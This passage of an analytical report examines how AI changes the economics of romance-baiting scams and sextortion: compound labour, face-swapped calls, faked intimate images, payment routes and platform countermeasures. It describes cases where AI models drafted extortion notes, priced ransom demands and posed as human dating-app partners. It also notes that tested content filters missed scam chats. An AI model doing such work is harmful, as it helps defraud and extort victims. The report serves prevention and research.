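| Ten times as many | 26 | 65 | 4.6 times |
| Full automation | 0 | 39 | 7.7 times |

Full automation could raise output per worker at most 7.7-fold, because the division would still need the 39 senior staff. A tenfold improvement in chat work would achieve little more than half of that increase.

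The number of victims might not rise. If the 39 senior workers are already fully occupied, a model that gained the trust of ten times as many people would only leave more people waiting for senior staff. The division would save on labour but would not defraud more people unless it trained some of the former chat workers for the senior jobs. If the senior staff have time to spare, they could take on more victims immediately, and output per worker could rise more than 7.7-fold.

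A longer queue could still increase total losses, even if the number of victims stayed the same, because senior staff could choose the richest people in it. The Cambodian group behind the fake Indonesian dating service already had a way to do this. OpenAI found that the group used ChatGPT to produce daily reports on its targets, including an estimate of how much money to take from each in the final stage.

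AI may also speed up the work of senior scammers. All 145 insiders said that compounds left the final step of getting the money to experienced people, who had to improvise and respond to doubts. But in the Indonesian case, the scammers who took over after the first chats used ChatGPT to write and translate messages that pressed victims to pay. They also used it to analyse accounts and to translate between supervisors and workers. People still handled the victims, but ChatGPT could let each of them handle more.

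The 87% comes from a single division, and other groups may divide the work differently. It also covers both first contact and trust-building, so automating only trust-building would save less than the table shows. The 300 staff may not include the guards and cooks who serve the whole compound, which would need fewer of them if it held fewer workers.

### Trafficked workers or software

Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that cost was the main barrier to full automation, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than direct access to a model.

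A rough calculation suggests how this comparison may have changed. Squire's simulated furniture sales cost at most 1.5 cents each, so 100 conversations a day at that price would cost at most $1.50. Romance chats would cost more because they are longer and the model has to process a summary of previous days each time it replies. If each day's chat cost ten to twenty times as much as a furniture sale, 100 of them would cost $15 to $30. The AI-written characters that posed as victims cost about $2 a day at most, though they may have handled fewer conversations.

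A trafficked worker might still cost less than $15 a day. Compounds have to feed, house and guard their workers, but they recover some of the cost by charging the workers. One insider received a bill for "breathing seaside air". OpenAI found that the Poipet network kept records of workers' debts, salary deductions and fines. The insiders may well have been right when they spoke, and may still be right about some compounds.

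Yet the price of a model is only part of the comparison, since a group also has to set up the system and replace banned accounts. Content filters would probably have caused the group little trouble, because the three that Gressel and colleagues tested didn't correctly flag any of their simulated romance-baiting chats. Using workers also carries risks, since they can escape and give evidence, and a building full of captives is easier for the police to find than a few people with laptops.

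Scam groups' actions so far suggest that they still want workers. The Poipet network used ChatGPT for its conversations but also advertised "chatter" jobs that came with flights, meals and accommodation. ABC News reports that satellite images show at least 25 new compounds in Myanmar since a crackdown in late 2025. Some may only replace closed sites, but criminals would have little reason to build them if software had already made workers unnecessary.

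Gressel and colleagues think full automation is inevitable as models become cheaper and governments put more pressure on compounds. This is plausible, especially since newer models can carry out long tasks with much less supervision. But their argument is about incentives and doesn't establish how quickly compounds will change. Compounds have already paid for their buildings and guards, and they can gain a lot by having each worker handle more chats. If each worker handled five times as many, the Myanmar division could do the same work with 91 people, based on the figures in the table.

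The insiders' comparison also applies only to groups that have trafficked workers. Without a model, a scammer who works alone has only his own time, which limits him to a few victims, so he may gain more from automation than a compound does. Small groups that could never have run a compound might also take up romance-baiting, and efforts to close compounds would do little to stop them.

### Face-swapped calls and cloned voices

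People who doubt an online partner often ask for a video call. Face-swapping software lets a scammer appear on the call with the face from the profile pictures. At least 75% of the 34 insiders said their operations used AI-made media of this kind. The typical example was a short face-swapped call to "verify" the persona. Frank on Fraud's blog post *How ChatGPT Helps Scammers Execute Killer Fraud Schemes* describes a Telegram channel with over 131,000 members that offers scammers face-swapping and other AI services. Some members may be inactive, fake or just curious, so the channel's size doesn't show how many scammers make such calls.

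Without face-swapping, scammers who were asked for a video call could make excuses or have a stand-in take it. Insiders described calls as rare and brief, so face-swapping saves a compound very little labour, and somebody still has to sit in front of the camera.

Face-swapping may matter more for the success rate. As an invented example, suppose 30 of 100 victims ask for a video call and half of those leave if they don't get one. The scammer keeps 85 victims without calls and up to 100 with convincing ones, an increase of up to 18%. The gain would be smaller for a group that already had a good stand-in for calls, but the extra victims are valuable because the scammer has already spent weeks on them. To measure the real effect, researchers would need to know how often victims ask for calls and how many leave after an excuse, a stand-in or a face-swapped call.

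A short video call is no longer good evidence that someone is who they claim to be, and anyone who advises potential victims to ask for one should tell them this.

There is much less evidence on voice cloning. Gressel and colleagues group faked faces and voices together and give no separate figure for voices. Their experiment and the one by Kleinert and colleagues allowed only text, so neither shows whether a voice would have increased or reduced trust.

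Most romance scammers have little need to clone a real person's voice, because the victim has never heard the invented partner speak. They only need a voice that suits the persona's age, sex and nationality, which a colleague could provide. Cloning is more useful to scammers who impersonate a real person, such as a celebrity or the victim's grandchild. Reports of cloned voices in other kinds of fraud are therefore weak evidence that romance scammers use them.

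### Shorter conversations in sextortion

These findings apply much less to sextortion, because the offender usually makes the threat too soon to benefit much from a model that can keep up a friendship for a week. Kleinert and colleagues studied 15-minute exchanges, which are closer in length to sextortion chats, but they found no advantage for the model in small talk. Neither the small talk nor the emotional questions in their study resembled flirting.

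Sextorters also have less labour to save. In the earlier invented example, automating every chat could raise the offender's hourly income at most 2.36-fold, compared with at most 7.7-fold for the Myanmar division. An offender who works alone could still benefit from a model that keeps several chats going while he deals with one victim, but his other work would limit his gains much sooner than it would for a compound.

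Live face-swapping could help an offender get a victim to undress on a video call. But the offenders reported to Scam Survivors were recording victims on Skype long before such software was widely available, so they evidently could manage the calls without AI.

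## Obtaining or faking intimate images

To get an intimate image, a sextorter can persuade the victim to send one or to undress on a video call, steal one from the victim's account, or fake one from an ordinary photograph. AI has changed faking the most, because image software can now quickly produce fakes that used to require some skill at photo editing. In the police cases that researchers have examined, though, most offenders still relied on persuasion.

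### Persuasion, theft and faking

Offenders often persuade victims by proposing a swap. In the typical case that NSK describes, the offender and the victim agree to exchange pictures or undress on a video call, on the condition that neither shares the material. The victim therefore thinks they are both taking the same risk.

How offenders get intimate images varies with where they met the victim. Rasmussen and Poulsen found that offenders got the image in a chat in 65% of the cases that began on social media. In cases that began on dating services, they got it in a chat 59% of the time and in a video call 32% of the time.

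Many people refuse to send intimate images. WeProtect Global Alliance cites research commissioned by Snapchat in six countries, in which 31% of the teenagers approached by sextorters shared a compromising picture. The offenders spent time on the other 69% without getting a real image to threaten them with.

A thief can take an intimate image without the victim's agreement, but only if the victim has one in an account the thief can get into. Someone who fakes an image needs only an ordinary photograph and may never contact the person in it. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that works to remove child sexual abuse images from the internet, gives an example in *New guidance for parents and carers as AI-manipulated images of children* (2026). A gang took pictures of pupils from a British school's website, used AI to turn them into more than 100 sexual images, and tried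 to blackmail the school.

### Why faking is a separate track

The table compares the three methods across the nine steps.

| Step | Persuasion | Theft | Faking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Set up a believable profile | Find a way into accounts, or a seller of stolen images | Get image software and an account for sending threats |
| Target selection | Look for people likely to chat | Look for poorly protected accounts | Look for people with public photographs and visible contacts |
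| First contact | Send a greeting | Trick the victim into giving access, or skip this step | Skip |
| Move to a private channel | Often | Skip | Skip |
| Trust-building | Flirt for minutes or hours | Skip | Skip |
| Lever | Receive or record a real image | Copy a real image | Make a false image |
| Demand | Threaten someone who has been chatting with him | Threaten a stranger | Threaten a stranger who knows the image is false |
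| Payment | Direct the victim to a payment service | Same | Same |
| Aftermath | Demand more, share the image or drop the victim | Same, or sell the image | Same, or make new images |

An offender who fakes an intimate image doesn't need to find someone willing to chat. The victim therefore has no chance to stop the crime before the threat by becoming suspicious, refusing to send a picture or mentioning the conversation to a friend. Those chances would remain if AI only shortened the chat. Measures that interrupt the chat won't block sextortion that uses faked images.

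Some offenders also use fakes after contacting a victim in the usual way. In a report to NCMEC that WeProtect Global Alliance quotes, a stranger chatted with a child online, then sent faked explicit pictures and threatened to show them to the child's Instagram friends. The offender still had to make contact first, so the fakes only replaced real images as the blackmail material.

Faking images of people who sent none could be profitable even if fakes frighten people much less than real images do. In the invented sextortion example from earlier, the offender chats with 100 people, receives 20 images and earns about $13.80 an hour. Suppose he then fakes images of the other 80 people and spends an hour threatening each of them. At $200 per payment, he would earn more per hour than he does from his usual work if more than 7% of them paid, compared with the 30% who paid among those who had sent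 real images.

He could also skip the chats. Suppose he spends three minutes on each of 1,000 strangers, faking an image and sending a threat, and then an hour on each of the 20 who answer. He would work 70 hours, and if five people (0.5% of those he threatened) paid, he would earn slightly more per hour than before.

That calculation leaves out the cost of accounts. A threat with an explicit picture gives a platform much better grounds for closing an account than a greeting does, and he would send 1,000 threats instead of 20. If he lost a $70 account after every 100 threats, he would need nine payments instead of five. Quick account closures could therefore hurt this track more than the ordinary one.

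### The Danish figures

Claims about faked images have grown stronger. In 2024, WeProtect Global Alliance wrote that AI tools meant offenders no longer needed to trick a child into sharing a picture, but that offenders were using these tools against children in only a small number of cases. ThePrint's *AI-powered sextortion seeing a surge worldwide due to its 'effectiveness'* (2026) reports that INTERPOL said AI had rapidly made the problem worse. For the marked rise that Danish police reported, Rasmussen and Poulsen cite an article of 9 February 2026 in the newspaper *Politiken*.

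Rasmussen and Poulsen's own cases are from the same winter. Police registered them between 11 December 2025 and 28 February 2026. About 23 of the 334 cases (7%) involved manipulated images. In another 34, they couldn't tell how the offender had obtained the image. Even if all 34 involved manipulated images, the share would be only 17%.

The 7% can include images made without AI, however. Rasmussen and Poulsen used this category when victims said that they had shared nothing intimate and that the picture showed somebody else or came from AI. An offender can pass off a stranger's body as the victim's without using AI. The category also depends on what victims told the police, and some may have been too embarrassed to admit that a picture was real.

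The figure could also be too low. Rasmussen and Poulsen recorded one method per case, so they would probably have counted a case under persuasion if the offender got a real picture and later added fakes. People who receive an obvious fake may also be less likely to go to the police.

Cases involving manipulated images can rise sharply and still make up a small share of the total. If such images appeared in 1% of the 1,538 Danish reports in 2024 and 7% of the 1,842 in 2025, the number of these cases would have risen more than eightfold, from about 15 to 129, but 93% of cases in 2025 would still have involved some other method. The 1% is invented, because the study covers only eleven weeks and NSK gives no yearly figures for AI-made images. To measure the rise, the police would have to record the origin of the image in every case and use the same definition each year.

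The Norwegian figures are similar. More than 90% of cases involved genuine pictures, which leaves less than 10% for fakes, theft and bluffs together. The Norwegian cases ended in October 2024, over a year before the Danish ones began, so comparing the two countries gives no sign that faking had taken over in the meantime.

The largest American counts of sextortion don't separate real images from fakes. One is NCMEC's count of 50,000 reports of financial sextortion. The other is the FBI's 2025 total of more than 75,000 submissions involving sextortion, reported in News4JAX's *FBI Jacksonville urges families to protect children from online predators* (2026).

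The sex of the victims is indirect evidence of how often offenders use fakes. WeProtect Global Alliance expected faking to put more girls at risk, because an offender who can fake images no longer has to find boys willing to swap pictures. Yet only 58 of the 1,749 victims in the Danish police's 2025 cases were women or girls. The IWF's *Sexually Coerced Extortion* reports that boys were the victims in 92% of the sextortion reports it assessed over three years, and in 98% of those in 2025. If fakes had replaced a large share of real images, more of the victims should have been female, unless offenders believe that boys are more likely to pay.

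### Fakes by classmates and fakes for money

Surveys of young people give higher figures but cover a wider range of behaviour. Thorn's *Sexual Extortion & Young People* (2025) describes an autumn 2024 survey of 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20. In Thorn's *The state of sextortion in 2025*, 13% of young victims said that someone had extorted them with an AI-made nude, and 44% said that someone had recorded them or taken screenshots without their consent.

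The 13% is almost twice the Danish share, but only about one in five of the victims in Thorn's data faced a demand for money. Others faced demands for more sexual images or for a relationship, and one in three knew the offender offline, most often as a partner, a friend or someone from school. Fakes could have featured in anywhere from none to about 65% of the money cases, depending on how many of the 13% faced a demand for money. The 13% is also probably only a few dozen people, so it is an imprecise figure even for sextortion in general.

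Many young people make faked nudes of each other without demanding anything. The Star's *More than 1 in 10 US students say they know of peers* (2024) reports an earlier Thorn survey in which at least one in nine students knew of classmates who had done so. FOX 13's *AI deepfake pornography targeting teens is rising, new survey warns* reports a survey in which one in 17 people aged 13 to 20 said they had been targeted with faked explicit images.

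Faked nudes can do serious harm, but the number of people targeted by them is a poor measure of sextortion for money. One in five of the teenagers in Thorn's 2024 survey had experienced some form of sextortion. If the rate was similar among the young adults, and 13% of victims were extorted with a fake, then about 2.6% of all respondents were. That is less than half of the one in 17 (5.9%) who had been targets of faked nudes, and only some of the 2.6% would have faced a demand for money.

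British figures have the same limitation. The IWF helps run Report Remove, a service that lets under-18s ask for sexual images of themselves to be taken down. It received 1,894 reports in 2025, according to the IWF's *Nine reports a week from UK children facing online 'sextortion'*. In 397 of them (21%), the child believed that at least some of the images were fake. That count comes from the IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026), which gives another 420 such reports for the first half of 2026.

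The number of reports with suspected fakes has more than doubled, from about 33 a month to 70. Some of the increase may come from a change to the IWF's form, which only began letting children mark an image as fake in 2025. The totals don't show whether a classmate or a criminal group made the images.

In 2025, the IWF confirmed 221 reports with suspected fakes and took action on 397 reports of sextortion. It does not publish how many reports were in both groups, so suspected fakes could have featured in anywhere from none to 56% of the sextortion reports. The IWF already records both facts, so it could probably find the figure by counting the reports in both groups and noting which of them included a demand for money.

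### How much pressure a false image creates

A faked image can threaten a victim who knows it is false, because other people might believe it. The child in the NCMEC report, who gave the offender debit card details, told the centre that the pictures and a video looked "SCARY real". This case shows that extortion with faked images can succeed, but it doesn't show how often it does.

Fakes probably work less well than real images. A victim who sent nothing can tell a parent about the threat without admitting to a mistake. He can also warn his friends before the offender contacts them. If there was no chat beforehand, the offender knows less about him and has no embarrassing messages to publish with the picture.

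But a denial may not be enough, because friends who see a convincing picture can't easily tell whether it is real, and even those who believe the victim will have seen it. The offender can also make the image more humiliating than anything the victim would have sent. Some victims might pay to avoid explaining a picture, especially if they expect a parent or an employer not to believe them.

NCIS suggested that awareness of fakes also makes real images less frightening. If so, an increase in faked images might lower the share of victims who pay, whether the images are real or faked, although offenders could threaten many more people.

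Report Fraud's *Sextortion*, the British police's advice to victims, warns that offenders may claim to have hacked someone's pictures and contacts whether or not this is true. A faked picture probably frightens people more than a bluff like this, because they can see what their friends would see, but its uplift is only how much better it works than the bluff.

No one seems to have published payment rates by type of image. Victims paid in 30% of all the Danish cases, but Rasmussen and Poulsen don't give separate rates for real and manipulated images. Only about 23 cases involved manipulated images, which is too few to estimate a payment rate precisely. If seven of those victims (30%) had paid, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 51%.

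If the share stayed at 7%, a full year of Danish reports would contain about 130 cases involving fake images, enough to detect whether fakes halve the payment rate. But the reports could make fakes look more effective than they are, because people who ignore a fake may not report it, while those who pay have a stronger reason to. Records from offenders' phones would be better evidence, since they would include the people who never answered.

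### Manipulated recordings of wealthy men

In June 2026, The Jerusalem Post's *AI-powered sextortion scam targets high-profile Israelis and Americans* described a scam that targets wealthy men, particularly men in relationships, through video calls. A man who answers sees an undressed woman. The criminals record the call, use AI to make her look like a child in the recording, and threaten to report him as a sex offender unless he pays.

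This makes denial harder than with an ordinary fake, because the man did take the call and his own face in the recording is real. He may also be afraid to go to the police, because he would have to show them what looks like evidence of a serious crime. WeProtect Global Alliance reports that sextorters already threaten to frame victims for sending intimate pictures to a child, and AI lets them add apparent proof.

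The criminals reportedly study targets on LinkedIn and Facebook to find people with a relationship or career to lose. That takes more work than messaging teenagers in bulk, but a wealthy man could pay far more than the $200 in the invented example. This kind of sextortion may therefore depend more on choosing the right targets than other kinds do.

The evidence for this method is thin. The article relies on one person, Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cyvore, who also recommends his company's tool for checking links. Segal doesn't say how many cases there have been, and he says he is only guessing that many victims pay. The one victim he describes in any detail happened to be with his wife during the call, which is how the scheme came to light. Police and banks could reasonably watch for the method, but nobody yet knows whether it is common.

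### Stolen images

Offenders can also skip the flirtation by stealing images, which doesn't require AI. In August 2026, the FBI warned that offenders were breaking into social media and other personal accounts to steal explicit pictures. Some use leaked data to try large numbers of passwords. Others pose as a platform's customer service staff or send false security alerts to trick people into giving them access. A language model could help write these messages, but the warning doesn't mention AI.

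The thieves mostly post the pictures or sell them on criminal marketplaces, often with the victim's name and contact details. The FBI lists sextortion among the harms that may follow. A buyer gets a genuine image without having to steal it, so he could go straight to making demands.

A stolen image has an advantage over a fake because the victim knows it is real. But scammers can steal intimate images only from people who keep them in an account, and following the FBI's advice to avoid storing them there and to use two-factor authentication would make theft harder. Those precautions don't stop someone from making a fake from an ordinary public photograph.

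Theft also seems to be rare in sextortion for money. Hacking supplied the image in 1% of the Danish cases. Nearly all of the hacking cases appear to have begun on messaging services (a category that includes email, text messages and phone calls), where hacking accounted for 12% of 33 cases. The FBI's warning did not give a number of victims, and the agency is asking people whose pictures were stolen to fill in a form so it can learn how widespread the problem is.

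If laws or refusals by AI companies made fakes harder to produce, some offenders might switch to stolen images or bluffs. Most offenders in the Danish and Norwegian cases would not need to switch, because they got real pictures by asking for them.

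## Making threats, collecting money and targeting victims again

Once an offender has an intimate image, he can make the threat in a few lines. He typically names the relatives or friends who will receive the image, sets a deadline and insists on immediate replies. Ayomide threatened to send his Canadian victim's picture to the boy's family, friends and boss, according to Frontline. After the boy paid, he asked whether they were done, and the reply was "Not just yet."

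A language model can't improve such messages much. Offenders already copy them from one another, and most of the fear comes from the image and the names of people the victim knows. In the earlier invented sextortion example, persuading one more person to pay would raise the offender's income by 17%, but nobody seems to have tested whether better wording would make even that much difference.

A model could help the offender more by saving him time. Demanding constant replies keeps him busy as well as the victim, which limits how many people he can threaten at once. In the example, threats take up 23% of his time, so automating all of them would raise his hourly income from about $13.80 to $18. If software already handled his chats, automating the threats too would raise his hourly income from about $33 to $72. Victims might also suffer more, because software could keep up the pressure all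 night.

### Extortion demands written by a model

The clearest documented case involves stolen company data. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs programs, to attack at least 17 organisations in about a month. The victims included healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. He threatened to publish their data unless they paid.

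Claude analysed the stolen financial records to decide how much to demand. It then wrote ransom notes that cited each organisation's finances, its number of employees and the regulations it might have broken. The notes demanded $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, set deadlines of 48 to 72 hours and threatened growing penalties for delay.

The case shows that a model can carry out the whole demand step, but not that it does it better than a person. Anthropic doesn't say how many organisations paid, and there is no comparison with notes that criminals wrote themselves.

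Claude's method of setting the price would be harder to use in sextortion. A company's accounts show what it can afford, while a sextorter may have only a picture and a list of friends. He could have a model guess the victim's income from a public profile, which would work better for adults with visible careers than for teenagers. If that raised the average payment in the invented example from $200 to $260, his income would rise by 30%, the same increase as from automating every threat. But offenders can already bargain, and the wide range of losses in the Danish cases suggests they don't all ask for a fixed price.

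Claude also drew up plans for other ways to make money from the stolen data. One was to extort individuals named in the files, such as an organisation's major donors, with a suggested range of demands for each person. This is the part of the case closest to sextortion, but Anthropic doesn't say that the criminal tried it.

In more recent cases, AI contributed mainly to the theft. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a hacking group that steals data and threatens to leak it. In one attack, AI agents did nearly all the work of stealing login credentials for more than 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours. Another criminal stole about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and sought $1.5 million to $2.5 million through extortion or by selling the data.

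Faster hacking would help the few sextorters who steal images from accounts, but most would gain nothing from it.

### Why senior staff finish romance-baiting scams

In romance-baiting, the scammer has to persuade the victim to invest instead of frightening him into paying. He shows the victim false profits on a fake trading platform, often lets him withdraw a small sum to convince him it works, and then presses for larger investments. When the victim tries to take out more money, the scammer invents a fee or says the account is frozen.

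According to Gressel and colleagues, compounds give this stage to senior staff because they are skilled at answering doubts and because one mistake can waste weeks of work. The researchers expect people to keep this job even after AI takes over the earlier conversations.

The argument is strongest for rich victims. Suppose a senior scammer spends ten hours on each victim and costs the group $20 an hour. Replacing him with software saves $200 per victim. For a victim who might pay $50,000, the group loses money if the software lowers the chance of payment by more than 0.4 percentage points. For a victim who might pay $500, it loses money only if the chance falls by more than 40 points.

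A group that follows this logic would automate the small cases first and leave rich victims to its best people. It could then pursue people it now drops for having too little money. The number of victims could rise greatly without AI replacing any senior staff.

The argument about skill has weakened since the insiders gave their interviews. AI agents that can steal data from dozens of companies can probably run a trading site with fake balances. It is less certain that they can overcome a victim's doubts as well as an experienced scammer, since nobody has published a comparison with current models.

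Scammers who work alone have no senior colleague to take over, so they might use AI even if it is less skilled. In 2025, Anthropic found a Telegram bot that offered AI-written replies for various stages of romance scams and had more than 10,000 monthly users. It isn't clear how many of them were scammers or used it to ask for money.

Some scammers avoid the difficult final stage. In its 2026 report, Anthropic describes a China-based studio that used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play most of the people on them. The apps advertised their service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people and produced about 2.36 million messages, an average of at most about 94 per person.

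When users ran out of in-app coins, they had to buy more to keep matching and chatting. They paid in small amounts as they talked, so the studio never had to persuade anyone to hand over $50,000. The studio hired real people for tasks that Claude couldn't do, such as live video calls. Anthropic gives no revenue figures, so the profits may have been much smaller than those from romance-baiting. But these apps came closer to full automation than anything the compound insiders described.

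### How the money reaches the offender

*Sextortion in mortgage banking* (2025), a compliance blog's summary of FinCEN's advice to banks, describes several ways sextortion victims pay. They may post cash, cheques or money orders to a third party. Some pay by wire transfer, according to American Banker's *FinCEN warns of surge in financially motivated sextortion*. The table compares four common payment routes.

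| Route | What the victim does | What the offender needs |
|---|---|---|
| Gift card | Buys a card and sends a picture of its code | A way to spend or resell the value |
| Transfer service | Sends money for someone to collect | A person who can collect it |
| Payment app | Pays a phone number or email address | An account, often a money mule's |
| Cryptocurrency | Buys it online or at a kiosk, then sends it on | A digital wallet and a way to turn the contents into ordinary money |

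Cryptocurrency kiosks are machines that let people buy cryptocurrency with cash. In a separate notice, FinCEN (2025) warns that criminal organisations may also use these kiosks to launder money instead of smuggling cash.

Romance-baiting relies heavily on cryptocurrency. *A Sinister Fattening* (Ordekian, Papasavva and colleagues, 2024) analysed 143 cryptocurrency scams reported to a Californian regulator, most of them romance-baiting in a broad sense that includes fake friendships. Of the 143 scams, 124 involved a fake trading platform and 33 used well-known, genuine exchanges. A real exchange makes the scheme look more trustworthy, and a bank may see only a customer paying a legitimate business. The victim then sends the cryptocurrency from the exchange to the scammers, who move it through a chain of transactions to hide where it came from.

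AI adds little to any of these transfers. A model can write messages to recruit mules, but the offender still needs someone willing to receive the money. In the invented sextortion example, a mule's usual cut would cost the offender $240. AI could reduce that cost if it let him get his own accounts for less.

### Accounts under false identities

An offender can open an account in an invented person's name or with somebody else's documents. Image models can help forge documents, and an AI agent can fill in the applications.

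Suppose an account under a false identity costs $100 to open, while a mule keeps 20% of the money received. The false account is cheaper only if it receives more than $500 before the payment company closes it, which would take three payments of $200. If AI cut the cost to $20, one payment would be enough. AI could therefore make it worthwhile to use accounts that last only a few hours, if the offender can move the money out in time.

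Some evidence suggests that criminals are trying this. In 2025, Anthropic reported that someone had used Claude to help build a service selling synthetic identities, but did not say how many customers the service had or how often the identities passed checks. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a criminal who automated opening verified accounts at exchanges and marketplaces and kept them for later use. Much of that system was ordinary automation, so it is hard to tell how much a language model added.

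The same criminal also tricked real people into completing identity checks and then took over their verified sessions. He may have found that invented identities weren't good enough for some services, or he may just have wanted a second supply of accounts.

### Fake investment sites

Even a group that bought a new fake investment site for $200 every week would spend $10,400 a year, so AI can't save it much on sites. Ordekian and colleagues cite an average payment of $4,593 in this type of scam, so three payments of that size would more than cover the cost.

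Speed and variety may matter more than price. If a site disappears while a victim has money in it, he may realise it was a fraud, so the scammers need a replacement quickly. AI can also make each copy different enough that finding one doesn't lead investigators to the rest. The dating-app studio varied the code of its apps to keep app stores from linking them.

A model could also handle the site's customer support. In seven of the Californian cases, several scammers appeared to be working together. Typically, one persuaded the victim to invest, and another posed as customer support when the victim couldn't withdraw money. Ordekian and colleagues think one person probably played both parts. A chatbot could take over the customer support role without arousing much suspicion, because real financial companies also use chatbots this way.

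### Recovery scams and lists of past victims

Only five of the 143 Californian cases were recovery scams, in which someone charges a fraud victim a fee to get the lost money back. This count doesn't show how many fraud victims receive such offers.

Better writing probably helps a scammer more when he poses as a lawyer to target a victim again than when he makes a sextortion threat. A fake lawyer may have to send long, formal letters and answer detailed questions, and mistakes could give him away. OpenAI has found criminals using its models for this purpose. *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (Sophia, 2026) reports that several accounts targeted fraud victims by posing as law firms and impersonating real attorneys and American law enforcement. According to OpenAI, the Poipet network also used ChatGPT in schemes that involved impersonating law enforcement.

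A list of past victims is valuable because everyone on it has already paid a scammer. AI can make the list more valuable by sorting the other information scammers have stored about each person. In 2025, Anthropic found that a member of a Russian-speaking crime forum had used Claude to turn stolen browsing records into profiles of people's interests and habits. There is no evidence that he used the profiles to defraud anyone.

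A romance scam group could build better profiles of its victims from its own chats, which may already mention a victim's job, family and savings. It could then make a fake offer to recover the victim's money, citing the exact sum lost. A worker could do the same by rereading the chats, but a model could do it for thousands of people at little cost.

### The complaint against Digital Forensics Corporation

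Victims may also lose money to companies that advertise help. In one case that is not about AI, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) filed a complaint in October 2026 against Digital Forensics Corporation, an Ohio company that sold help to sextortion victims. The FTC alleges that the company, its owner and several affiliates took at least $60 million between February 2023 and July 2026 for services they often didn't provide. A federal court has temporarily halted the company's activities (FTC, 2026) but has not yet decided whether the allegations are true (Arntz, 2026, *Sextortion "help" firm took $60 million from victims, FTC alleges*).

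According to the complaint described in Smalley's *FTC: Company netted at least $60 million* (2026), the company charged $1,499 to $20,000 for a first package that was supposed to stop the extortion and locate the offender. The complaint alleges that staff instead blocked the offender through the victim's account settings, made up chat transcripts and reused saved map coordinates, usually in Nigeria or the Philippines, then pressed every customer to buy a second package. The company did not respond to Smalley's request for comment.

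The alleged sales methods played on the same fears as sextortion. Staff adapted a script to each customer, warning members of the military about a dishonourable discharge and married people that the offender might contact their spouses and in-laws. They also allegedly told customers that blocking the offender was "the last thing you want to do", although the FBI has long recommended it.

If the allegations are true, some victims lost far more to the company than to the person who threatened them. Its lowest price was about three times the median loss among Danish victims who paid. The total is about $17 million a year, equal to 14% of the extortion losses reported to the FBI for 2025.

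The company allegedly found customers through advertisements on Google, YouTube, X and other platforms, so it didn't need stolen lists or software to pick out victims. A language model could write the fake transcripts and adapt the sales script for less money, but at these prices the savings on labour would be small compared with the profit. Before they search for help, victims need to know that they can keep the messages as evidence, block the offender and report the crime without paying anyone.

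## Preventing the crime by changing platforms and payments

Social media companies, phone makers and payment services can interrupt these crimes without knowing who the offender is or whether he uses AI. Some controls limit things that AI can't easily supply, such as established accounts, while others give the victim more time. Companies have published very few evaluations with a comparison group, so most controls have to be judged by how they work and what victims describe.

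### New accounts and messages from strangers

At the preparation stage, a platform can make fake accounts harder to create by asking new users for a phone number or an identity document and by checking for multiple accounts on one device. These checks burden everyone who joins, especially people without documents or with good reasons to stay anonymous. AI can help scammers forge a document, but it doesn't supply phones or phone numbers.

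Offenders can avoid these checks by taking over older accounts. WeProtect Global Alliance describes offenders who use hacked Instagram accounts and bots that fake a history of activity, so victims can't easily spot a fake themselves. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *An Analysis of Financial Sextortion Victim Posts Published on r/Sextortion* covers more than 6,500 posts by victims on a Reddit forum. One victim knew the usual signs of a scam but saw a normal number of followers, a high activity score on Snapchat and the same face in every picture.

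Platforms can make it harder for offenders to find targets by making under-18s' accounts private by default and no longer suggesting people for them to add. This mainly burdens teenagers who want an audience, such as young musicians. AI can't give an offender access to a private profile, but a teenager can by accepting a follow request. Offenders often send requests to a whole school or sports team so that later targets see mutual friends.

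The most promising control on first contact is a limit on how many strangers a new account can message. In the invented sextortion example from earlier, each first message brings in $1.20 on average. An account limited to 20 strangers would earn the offender $24, so he would lose money if the account cost him $70. A $10 account would still be profitable, so the limit works best alongside checks that keep accounts expensive. A language model can reword messages to get past a text filter, but it can't increase the number an account may send.

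Such limits also have to cover ordinary phone messaging. For *Hello, is this Anna?*, Oak and Shafiq (2025) interviewed 26 victims of romance-baiting. Many had first received a text or WhatsApp message that seemed meant for someone else, while six had met the scammer on a dating app. Oak and Shafiq recommend looking for patterns of unsolicited contact, which a messaging service can do without reading messages. This would sometimes wrongly flag businesses and people with a new phone number.

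A platform can show a warning when a new contact suggests moving to another app. But most people who move from a dating app to WhatsApp are just getting to know each other, and users may ignore a warning that is usually wrong. A scammer can also use AI to find wording that doesn't trigger the warning. Platforms could reduce both problems by showing it only when the contact's account is new or has asked many people to move.

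A romance scam usually lasts for months after the conversation leaves the dating app, so the app still has time to warn the victim. When it removes a scammer's account, it can notify everyone who talked to that account, including people who have since moved to Telegram. AI could make these notices more useful, because if a scammer uses it to talk to more people from one account, the app can warn more people when it removes that account. The notice would usually come too late for victims of sextortion.

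### Nude images and friend lists

Software on a phone can recognise a nude picture before the owner sends it and either show a warning or block it. The check happens on the device, so it works in encrypted apps, and it works whether a person or an AI wrote the messages that persuaded the victim. Blocking would stop adults from sharing pictures they want to share, so it makes more sense on children's phones. The software also has to cover video calls, because the image came from a video call in 22% of the Danish cases.

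Meta, which owns Instagram, reported in 2025 that more than 40% of the blurred nude images people received in one month stayed blurred. This is weak evidence about sextortion because it concerns images people received, not images they sent, and Meta gave no comparison group. A better test would show the warning to a random half of users, then compare how many people in each half sent a nude picture to a new contact and how many later reported extortion.

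Platforms can also weaken the threat by hiding a user's friends and followers from new contacts. This would be a small inconvenience for new friends, who would only have to wait to see the list. AI makes the measure less effective, because a program could find a victim's relatives by searching public information. Hiding the list would still slow down an offender who relies on making the threat within an hour. It wouldn't help against former partners like those in *Crime script analysis for adult image-based sexual abuse*, who already know whom to contact.

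For romance-baiting, the equivalent control is to check the investment site or app. Oak and Shafiq suggest that financial companies verify suspicious platforms. A list of known scam sites goes out of date quickly if AI can produce new ones, so checking a regulator's list of licensed companies should work better. The check also has to compare web addresses and payment details, since scammers can copy a real firm's name.

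### Stopping the threat

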